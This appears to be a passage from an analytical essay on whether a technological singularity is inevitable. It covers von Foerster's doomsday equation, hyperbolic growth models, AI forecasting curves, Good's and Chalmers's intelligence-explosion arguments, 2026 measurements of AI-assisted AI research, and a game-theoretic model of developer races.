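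The fraction 0.87 falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke and that the paper gives a margin of five and a half years either way. The paper contains other jokes. Von Foerster and his coauthors calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years from the population figures available to him, and Napoleon to within 30. Running the formula backwards, they found a solitary "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. They took this as a sign that their assumption about communication loses its meaning in the distant past.

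They were more serious about the mathematics. The historian Alan MacEachern recounts in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) that mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* calling the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and that the authors defended both the method and its conclusions in reply. Textbooks in genetics, ecology and demography cited the equation into the 1980s, usually without questioning it.

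The date has now passed, so the formula can be checked against population figures from the World Bank's *Population, Total for World*. The formula's growth rate at any moment is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until doomsday. The last column gives actual growth over the following year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula's growth rate | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
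| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4% | 0.8% |

For more than thirty years, the formula underestimated the world's population. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) describes a retrospective essay by the economist Javier Birchenall. According to Birchenall, hyperbolic growth consistently beat conventional projections, which kept underestimating population in the 1960s and 1970s. The mathematician Brad Willms noted in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, about halfway to doomsday, the population was still above the formula's prediction. The formula's curve overtook the actual population at about that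 time.

According to Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023), the actual growth rate peaked at 2.2 per cent in 1962 and 1963, two or three years after the paper appeared. It fell below the formula's rate in about 1975. By then the population was some 12 per cent larger than the formula predicted, and the curve took nearly two decades to catch up. For most of that time, anyone who compared only the totals would have thought the formula still worked.

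Even with doomsday moved to 2032, the late end of the margin of error, and the other constants unchanged, the formula gives about 25 billion people for 2025, compared with an actual population of 8.2 billion.

### Why growth left the curve

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer gave the hyperbola a firmer basis than coalitions. In his account, more people have more ideas, so technology improves at a rate proportional to population. Before modern times, better technology mostly fed more people instead of making them richer. If population stays proportional to technology, its growth rate is also proportional to its size, which is the case ε = 1. Kremer found some support in regions that rising seas separated after the last ice age. By 1500, the larger regions, which had started with more people, also had better technology and denser populations.

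This loop depends on people turning extra income into extra children, and they stopped doing that. As countries grow richer, death rates fall and then birth rates fall too, which demographers call the demographic transition. Pielke (2026), in *Doomsday Friday*, attributes the smaller families to rising incomes, more schooling and the move to cities. Technology kept improving, but this no longer made the population grow faster.

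Cohen says von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the equation but a little unfair to von Foerster and his colleagues, who end their paper by proposing that society set up a "peoplo-stat", a control on the birth rate that would hold the population constant. They calculated that this would require cutting births to about half the 1960 rate, or just over two children per family. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Some governments tried to force births down, with terrible consequences in India in the 1970s and in China under the one-child policy, but birth rates also fell across much of the world without coercion.

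The authors expected food supply to keep up with the population, as it had for a hundred generations. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, thinks they were largely right about this. Their mistake was to assume that the link between prosperity and births would also last. Birchenall illustrates this with an imaginary observer in 200 BCE, who would have extrapolated from the growth that followed the invention of farming and expected the world to reach its present population by the year 1000.

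### Infinite output

Economists and historians have since fitted similar curves to the world economy. In *Introduction to Social Macrodynamics* (2006), Andrey Korotayev, Artemy Malkov and Daria Khaltourina found that world output between the years 1 and 1973 closely followed a constant divided by the square of the time left until a final date. The square makes sense if population and output per person were both growing hyperbolically, because total output is their product. They observed that with these data von Foerster could also have announced an economic doomsday on Saturday 23 July 2005, when output would become infinite. World output stopped following the curve in the 1970s.

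Korotayev later applied the method to the milestones that Modis and Kurzweil had used. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), he fitted a hyperbola to the rate at which the milestones arrived and got a singularity in 2029. A separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gave 2027. Hindsight could have shaped both lists, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Unusually, Korotayev takes the date to mark an inflexion point, like the one that population growth has already passed, and does not expect progress to run away in the late 2020s.

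The most careful statistical version comes from David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he fitted a model to gross world product, the total value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Unlike von Foerster's single curve, the model includes random shocks, so it yields a range of possible futures with a probability for each. Given output in 2019, Roodman found an explosion to infinity "essentially inevitable", with a median date of 2047.

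This inevitability comes from the fitted equation. Once output is large and ε is above zero, ordinary shocks are too small to stop the growth, so nearly every simulated future ends in an explosion. Roodman calls this result implausible, and it does not show that nothing in the world could prevent an explosion. When he lets the economy use up natural resources as it grows, output no longer becomes infinite, and an explosion can turn into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy may be unstable over the long run, with a wide range of credible paths. In a companion essay, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he named AI as the most plausible source of another explosion, which he thought could be big without reaching infinity.

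Roodman's model fits recent history badly. A colleague of his reported in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that it gives an even chance of world output growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2043, roughly ten times the pace of recent decades. But Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that output per person at the economic frontier has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, even though world output accelerated greatly over the past 10,000 years.

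Davidson thinks one theory can explain both facts. Steady progress takes ever more researchers, as it did in the chip industry. While more output led to more people, the number of potential inventors grew faster and faster, and so did the economy. After the demographic transition, more output no longer led to more people, and growth stopped accelerating. If machines could do the work of researchers, a richer economy could build more of them, and growth could accelerate again. This argument is much better than extending the curve because it explains why the acceleration stopped and what might restart it. But it holds only if machines can replace people in most of the work that growth depends on.

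The economist William Nordhaus tested for signs of such a replacement in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He counted growth of 20 per cent a year as a singularity, rather than requiring a literal infinity. In his model, growth accelerates if computers and other capital can substitute easily enough for labour. Capital's share of national income should then rise, and productivity should grow faster and faster. Most of his tests came out negative. A few trends, including capital's share, were moving in the predicted direction, but so slowly that the economy would not cross his threshold until about 2100 or later. His data largely predate the AI systems of the 2020s, so the tests show that ordinary computing had not started an explosion in growth, but they are much weaker evidence about machines that can do research.

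### Shrinking doubling times in AI forecasts

The same mathematics appears in forecasts of AI, usually without the differential equation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their ability by a "time horizon", the length of task that a system completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. In 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the doubling time were constant, the growth would be exponential.

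Now suppose that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first takes T months, the total time for all of them is

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T/(1 − 0.9) = 10T

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the first interval. This is hyperbolic growth again, with ε of about 0.15, since 2^(−0.15) is about 0.9. Starting from a horizon of one hour and a first doubling of six months, the horizon passes 1,000 hours, about half a working year, after 39 months. It passes a million hours after 53 months and becomes infinite after 60. With a constant doubling time of six months, it would have only just passed 1,000 hours after 60 months.

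*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, came with a model that used this curve. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built the model to estimate when the first "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do the work of a leading company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. They estimated the time horizon such a system would need, then calculated when the trend would reach it. In some of their simulations the doubling time stayed constant, in a few it lengthened, and in a large share each doubling was 10 per cent shorter than the last. They justified the shortening by arguing that the trend had seemed to speed up in 2024, and that going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks.

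In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a critique of the model. He objected that the 10 per cent figure had little support in theory or data, and that the curve fitted METR's earlier measurements poorly. He also showed that the forecast hardly depended on how capable AI was at the start, because the shrinking intervals make the curve reach infinity within a few years from any starting point.

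In the six-month example, if today's systems could handle only one-second tasks instead of one-hour tasks, a 3,600-fold difference, they would be nearly twelve doublings further behind. On the shrinking curve they would still reach 1,000 hours after 54 months, only 15 months later than before. With a constant doubling time, the delay would be almost six years. The shrinking curve's forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed shrinkage, and much less on how capable AI is now.

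Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but he still thought the doublings would probably get faster. One of his group's reasons was that a time horizon, unlike a population, can be infinite without being physically absurd. An AI that met METR's reliability threshold on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by definition, although its abilities would be finite. An exponential can never describe that system, since it gives a finite horizon at every date. The argument makes some eventual speed-up reasonable, but it does not support a figure of 10 per cent or a speed-up that begins now.

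At the end of 2025 the group replaced the original model with the AI Futures Model, which it has used for its 2026 forecasts. The new model links the time horizon to "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, rather than directly to the date. Each doubling of the time horizon can still require less effective compute than the last, so the curve can still reach infinity at a finite level of effective compute. The date then depends on how quickly companies reach that level, which depends partly on how much AI speeds up its own development and how much shortages of computing power or harder research problems slow it down. The new model is an improvement because people can check these assumptions separately, though how much the compute needed shrinks with each doubling is still a judgement.

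### What an infinity in the equation shows

If an equation makes a physical quantity infinite at some date, at least one of its assumptions must fail before then. Pielke reads the doomsday paper in this way, as a demonstration that the trend could not continue for another century because of what would happen if it did.

The equation does not show how long before the date it will stop holding. A year before the date, von Foerster's formula gives 179 billion people, which would make all the land on Earth about as crowded as Bangladesh. It reaches one person per square metre only eleven hours before the date. Lack of standing room would therefore have ruled out only the last half-day of the curve. Actual population growth departed from the curve half a century before the date, for reasons unrelated to space.

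The infinity also doesn't show what will happen instead. Population growth slowed down, and Roodman's model with natural resources can end in collapse. METR's time horizon could become infinite without anything dramatic happening that day, because the measure would only have stopped distinguishing between systems. Predicting which of these outcomes will occur requires knowing which part of the feedback will break down, and the fitted curve doesn't provide that information.

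Hyperbolic curves are therefore weak support for the strong inevitability claim, since the trend is certain to break. But a forecast of rapid change can still be right even if its equation ends in an infinity. In the example with a 50-year limit, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to 20 per cent by year 45, when x is only ten times its starting value. A real economy might follow the curve that far and then leave it.

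## Whether self-improving machines make a singularity certain

I. J. Good based his argument for an intelligence explosion on what a machine could do once it was built, not on historical trends, so his conclusion could hold even if every recorded growth curve turned out to be an S-curve. It depends on whether each improvement in a machine makes the next one easier to achieve, and by how much.

### Good's "unquestionably"

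Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, puts the argument in two sentences. Written out in full, it has six steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. If people designed the ultraintelligent machine, it could therefore design a machine better than itself.
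5. That machine could design a better one still, and so could each of its successors.
6. So there would be an intelligence explosion.

The first three steps are little more than a definition and its consequence. Step 4 holds only if a better machine is possible, since even a superb designer cannot improve on the best possible machine.

The move from step 5 to step 6 is weaker, because a series of ever better machines may never get very far. The philosopher David Chalmers gives an example in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Suppose one generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers, the next improves on that by 5 per cent, the next by 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even if this continues forever, the gains compound to only about 21 per cent.

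Good also infers what would happen from what the machines could do. A machine able to design its successor may lack the chips, electricity, permission or inclination to do so. An explosion also has to be fast, but his argument doesn't specify how long a design takes. His "unquestionably" is therefore justified only if the improvements stay large, the time between them does not grow too much, and somebody or something keeps the process going, and his two sentences include no argument for any of these conditions.

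Good's claim of inevitability is conditional. He applied "unquestionably" only to what would follow once the machine existed, and he considered the machine itself only probable. He opened the paper by writing that human survival depends on building such a machine early, which suggests he thought people might fail to build it, or build it too late.

### Chalmers and the clause "absent defeaters"

Chalmers tried to supply what Good left out. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

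1. Absent defeaters, someone will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again absent defeaters.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is much slower than most singularitarians expect.

He gives two reasons to expect AI. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should manage it too.

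To get from human-level AI to AI+, which is more intelligent than any human, David Chalmers relies on an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because people cannot easily improve it to have more intelligent children. Brain simulation is not extendible either, because a more exact copy is no smarter than the original. Machine learning is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Today's AI systems come from machine learning, so this step of the argument looks stronger now than it did when Chalmers published it in 2010.

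The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on a "proportionality thesis", which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. This rules out the series that stalls at 21 per cent. Chalmers defends the thesis by saying that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing of importance. This shows that crossing one threshold can matter a great deal, but not that returns stay proportionate over many further steps. Chalmers does not need them to stay proportionate indefinitely, since a limited number of large enough steps would reach AI++. He still regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind.

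He also shows that the argument doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. It needs only an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise with it. That leaves open which other abilities would rise. Machines might become vastly better at programming and science without becoming much better at making peace.

Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. The definition has to be this narrow because, if a defeater were anything that prevented a singularity, the argument would reach only the trivial conclusion that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it. Diminishing returns do not count as a defeater, because they would make one of his premises false.

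Chalmers's conclusion is conditional, and some of the conditions are human choices. It makes an exception if people choose not to build the machines or stop others from building them, so the strong inevitability claim does not follow even if all his premises are true. He thinks a lack of motivation to create an intelligence explosion, or a motivation to prevent it, is most likely to stop one, although he finds it far from obvious that anything will. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) describes the result as likely "but not quite inevitable".

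Chalmers accepts that one machine with a strong desire to create better machines may be enough to produce a singularity if it is the first AI+. If other AI+ systems come first, they might control it and prevent a singularity, so the outcome would still depend on what people chose to build first.

### A race between speed and difficulty

Suppose a machine takes one year to design its successor. Each generation works 1.5 times as fast as the one before, but each design takes d times as much work as the last. Each design then takes d/1.5 times as long as the previous one.

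If d is 1.2, each round takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many rounds take a total of 1/(1 − 0.8), or five, years. If d is 1.8, each round takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, and there is no runaway. If d is exactly 1.5, every round takes a year and growth is exponential.

| Rounds completed | Speed of newest machine (first = 1) | Years elapsed, d = 1.2 | Years elapsed, d = 1.5 | Years elapsed, d = 1.8 |
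|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 3.4 | 5 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 58 | 4.5 | 10 | 26 |
| 20 | 3,325 | 4.9 | 20 | 187 |

Machines improve themselves in all three cases, each designing a better successor, as Good said it would. Whether an explosion follows depends on whether d is below 1.5.

Some early versions of the argument assumed the most favourable value without discussing it. Chalmers quotes Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, in which computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' own working time. Once the designers are computers, the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and the process finishes within four years. The speed gain is 2 and d is 1, so every doubling takes the same amount of work.

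There is no reason for d to stay constant. Suppose it starts at 1.2 and rises by 5 per cent each round. The rounds get shorter until the sixth and then get longer. The first ten take less than seven years and make the machines 58 times faster, but the next ten take about 135 years. The early rounds would look very much like an explosion to people living through them.

In real research, d is the extra work needed for each further improvement of the same size, counting both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. The chip industry's research effort rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, over some 21 doublings, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more effort than the last. The 1.5 is how much a better machine speeds up the whole research process, including time spent waiting for experiments, hardware or people. A machine that writes code ten times faster may speed up the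 whole process by much less.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky similarly recast Good's argument as a question about the returns on reinvesting intelligence in producing more intelligence. Although he had listed the singularity as a fact fifteen years earlier, he now called that question an open problem.

### Easy gains and slow steps

In his own contribution to his 1998 symposium, Robin Hanson argues against the assumption that d is 1. People usually make the easiest improvements first, he wrote, whereas some people imagine an engineer that redesigns itself to be 1 per cent smarter and then finds the next 1 per cent just as hard as the last. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls off. Factory workers' productivity also improves more slowly with time. Average IQ scores rose greatly over the twentieth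 century, but at a steady pace. Computers made engineers more capable for decades without accelerating Moore's Law, because the design tasks also got harder.

Hanson also distinguished a one-off jump in output from a lasting rise in growth. If smarter or faster machines make some kinds of work cheaper, output jumps, but the economy may then grow no faster than before. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated this after the symposium. Hanson pointed out that progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much effect on growth. Hal Finney replied that computers might still be too small a share of the world's total thinking power to matter. Once they made up most of it, problem-solving might grow as fast as computing did. Hanson answered that even then the economy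 would double perhaps every two years, which he doubted was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

Finney's reply is good, and the AI systems of the 2020s have made it stronger. In all of Hanson's historical cases, people did most of the research. A single improvement gives a single jump, but if the improved machine then produces another improvement, more jumps can follow, and growth accelerates if the gaps between them shrink. Hanson's examples still show that the gaps do not shrink automatically. Ten years later, in *Fund UberTool?* (Hanson, 2008), he accepted that tools sometimes improve one another unusually quickly. He wrote that such bursts usually run out, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Those precedents give some support to people who expect a fourth, but their small number suggests that most bursts of mutual improvement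 have little effect.

Vinge also took the possibility of failure seriously. In the same debate, he ranked a very rapid takeoff as the most likely future. The second most likely, he thought, was that there would be no singularity because people would never learn to manage the complexity of software.

Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity" because a human-level machine running at high speed would still have to do experiments, wait for their results, and secure money and people's cooperation. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before clear productivity gains appeared, because they first had to reorganise their work. He also asked why human-level machines should quickly find the way to superintelligence when humans had not.

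More's argument works better against sudden change in the world than against rapid progress in AI itself. AI researchers run most of their experiments on computers and don't have to wait for an election or a drug trial to finish before starting the next one. But AI research has slow steps too, and they limit the speed of the whole process. If machines do nine-tenths of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the process is only ten times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. *When AI builds itself*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, reports that human reviewers became the company's bottleneck once its AI system, Claude, was writing most of the code. The limit holds only while people do the slow part, and Anthropic has already added automated review. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI research into a year.

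Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, combines several of these points into a general case against the claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds the human level by orders of magnitude. Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow to produce this result. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. A model that Bostrom published in 2014 is far faster, with intelligence reaching infinity after 18 months. The first doubling takes 7.5 months, and by month 17.9 the total gain is already a factor of a thousand. Thorstad argues that claims of such unusual growth need unusually good evidence, and that proponents have offered only a few suggestive considerations.

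He adds that good ideas become harder to find because the easier ones are found first. A billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. In agriculture, developed countries raised research spending by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not solve this, because the problems themselves are harder. Even a small decline in research productivity would become very large over many cycles of self-improvement.

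The decline does compound, but so do the gains in speed. In the example where d is 1.2, the twenty-first task is 38 times harder than the first, yet the machines working on it are more than 3,000 times faster. Thorstad himself notes that Roodman and Davidson build falling research productivity into their models, and those models can still produce explosive growth. The chip figures are consistent with this. If each doubling of chip density had doubled the speed of chip research, a 14 per cent rise in difficulty would have been far too small to prevent a runaway. No runaway occurred because people did most of the research, and better chips did not make them think faster.

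Thorstad is right that anyone who calls an intelligence explosion certain needs much better evidence than Good or Chalmers gave. He also says it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, but falling research productivity alone cannot establish that. One would also have to know how much AI speeds up AI research.

### AI systems doing AI research

In 2026 companies and outside researchers began to publish measurements of AI's role in building AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, tracks how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to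 Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, 26 per cent of the work had reached AL4 by August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude at least collaborated closely with people on more than 90 per cent of the work, and none of it had reached AL5.

Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to supply ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The rise is too large for modest rating errors to explain. But the index measures Claude's share of the work, not how fast the work progresses. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks without making the next model arrive a quarter sooner, especially if other tasks were causing the delays.

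OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how often AI agents finish research tasks unaided. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves finished models to users. This unevenness matters because, as Amdahl's law implies, the tasks at which agents still fail take up a growing share of the total time as the others get faster.

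Judgement about which experiments to run might be one of those slow parts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of this judgement on 129 moments from real research sessions in early 2026, all chosen because the researcher had taken a detour. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then decided whether the model or the human had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. These scores do not show that the models have better judgement than researchers, because the test used moments where the human went wrong. On 127 other moments, where the human's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. The improvement from one model to the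 next is still some evidence against the view that research judgement is a permanent human bottleneck.

Claude agents have also carried out a whole research project, in an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026. They worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A method scored 0 per cent if the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent if it did as well as it would when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers scored about 23 per cent after roughly a week. The agents scored 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and Anthropic still finds that Claude falls well short when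 it has to choose the goals.

How much this weakness matters depends on how AI advances. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs come years apart and that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, machines could greatly speed up AI research while people still choose the problems. But if incremental improvements run out, d will rise until somebody has a better idea.

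All these results show that the feedback exists, since AI systems now do a substantial part of the work of building their successors, but not how strong it is. In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 of its research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its latest model as they would without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. It also estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed.

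Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate, which it interprets as implying that researchers would have to work about 40 times faster to double the pace of progress. It estimates that about five times faster would be enough. The figure in the AI Futures Project's model is around eight. A fourfold gain would bring the pace of progress close to double on the two lower estimates, but would change it much less on Anthropic's. People who study these systems closely therefore differ by a factor of about eight on the number that matters most for the strength of the feedback.

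Outside checks have not resolved this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually extensive access to the company. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the models themselves are also becoming harder to measure.

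Anthropic, which is as well placed as anyone to observe AI improving AI, calls fully autonomous self-improvement "not inevitable". It describes three possible futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the work while people set the direction, or AI systems build their own successors. It thinks that a stall is unlikely and that the evidence points towards the second.

*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to forecast where automated AI research will lead, and that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance. The worked example shows why, because its two cases are less than four months apart after five rounds. With d fixed at 1.2, the first five rounds take 3.4 years and infinitely many more follow within the next 1.6 years. With d rising by 5 per cent a round, the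 first five take 3.6 years and the process later becomes extremely slow.

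## Competition, technological determinism and restraint

Self-improving AI depends on people continuing to build and run the machines, which is why Chalmers made an exception for people deciding not to. Many singularitarians answer that nobody can realistically make that decision, because whoever holds back will lose to someone who doesn't. If they are right, people will build whatever they can build, and the claim that the singularity is inevitable unless people decide against it becomes nearly as strong as the claim that it is inevitable regardless.

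### Vinge's argument against bans

Vinge argued in 1993 that progress toward the singularity would continue even if every government understood the danger and was "in deadly fear" of it. He thought each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also argued that competition would favour more dangerous machines, because rules strict enough to control a superhuman machine would make it less capable than one without them.

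Vinge's argument from competition is in tension with his view that a superhuman machine would be nobody's tool and would be impractical to confine. Ordinary automation helps whoever owns it, but a government that believed Vinge would have little reason to want a superhuman machine first, since it would give that government no advantage over its rivals.

His argument is stronger when applied to each improvement separately. Each one gives its developer an advantage, and nobody knows which will be the last that people can control. A developer who stops early therefore gives up a definite advantage to avoid an uncertain danger. This makes a race plausible, but whether developers race depends on what they hope to gain and what they fear, and both can change.

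Vinge thought people had some influence over the singularity. He compared them to someone setting off an avalanche, who cannot stop it but has some "freedom to establish initial conditions". He added that it may not be clear which nudge is right.

### Two developers

Suppose developers A and B each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. In each cell of the table, the first number is the value of the outcome to A and the second is its value to B.

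| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With these payoffs Vinge is right, and trust doesn't help, because A does better by racing even if it is certain that B will hold back.

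Now suppose racing alone yields only 2, perhaps because the winner may lose control of what it built. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 2 by racing, so joint restraint is stable, meaning neither developer gains by abandoning it alone. But a race is also stable, because if B races, A still gets 2 by racing and only 1 by holding back.

Which of the two happens depends on trust. Let p be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, to A, while racing is worth 2 whatever B does. A should therefore hold back if p is above one half. If being left behind is worth 0 instead of 1, p has to be above two thirds.

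Verification can make restraint stable even if racing alone is worth 4. Suppose the developers agree to hold back, and inspectors catch a cheat with probability q, early enough for the other developer to start racing too. Both then get 2. Cheating against an honest partner is therefore worth 4(1 − q) + 2q, or 4 − 2q, on average. If q is above one half, this is less than the 3 each developer gets when both hold back. Inspectors who catch three cheats in four would reduce the value of cheating to 2.5. They would also limit the harm to an honest developer whose partner cheats. With both effects, a developer would hold back if it thought the other had a better than one in three chance of keeping the agreement.

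Repeated choices have a similar effect, since a developer that cheats this year can expect its rival to race next year. The prospect of retaliation doesn't deter cheating if the first superintelligence gives its owner a permanent lead, because there would be no next round. People who expect a sudden intelligence explosion therefore have more reason to fear a race than people who expect a gradual one.

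The number of developers matters too. If each of ten developers independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all ten do is 35 per cent. Vinge's argument gets stronger as the technology gets cheaper and more people can build it.

The model is too favourable to him in one respect, because it treats the rival's progress as independent of the leader's. Followers often copy leaders. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed an American design that spies had supplied. AI companies can likewise train their models on the outputs of stronger ones. If the leader stops, the followers may still develop the technology, but more slowly.

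Whether a machine that can be built will be built therefore depends on the payoffs, how far the developers trust each other and whether they can check what the others are doing, none of which follows from the machine being technically possible.

### Inventions that several people make at once

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along its own course and that society must follow. Competition is one argument for it, and the history of invention is another. The boldest recent version of the historical argument is *The future of AI is already written*, by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who run Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. They write that, to a first approximation, civilisation's future course "has already been fixed" by physical constraints and economic incentives, and that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly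 the same order "regardless of what choices we make now". They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but that will still reach the valley floor.

They support this with cases of simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and his colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who considered independent multiple discovery the normal pattern in science and thought that single discoveries needed special explanation.

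These cases are good evidence that inventions seldom depend on one person, but much weaker evidence that a society cannot refuse an invention. The inventors drew on the same published science and had similar prospects of profit or military support, and nobody was trying to stop them. A list of simultaneous inventions also leaves out any technology that everyone declined to develop.

Barnett and his colleagues also compare societies that developed apart. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, currency, a hereditary nobility and a tax bureaucracy, much as in Spain. Some of the parallels are weaker than they look. Barnett and his colleagues mention that both societies used zero, for example, but Spain had got it from India through the Arab world. There were also important differences. Mesoamericans put wheels on small clay figures but did not build carts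 as Europeans did, because they had no draught animals.

A third piece of evidence concerns AI itself. Barnett and his colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The short gap fits their view that inventions appear soon after they become possible. But the computing power existed partly because companies had already decided to spend heavily on AI, so it was not an external condition that forced those decisions.

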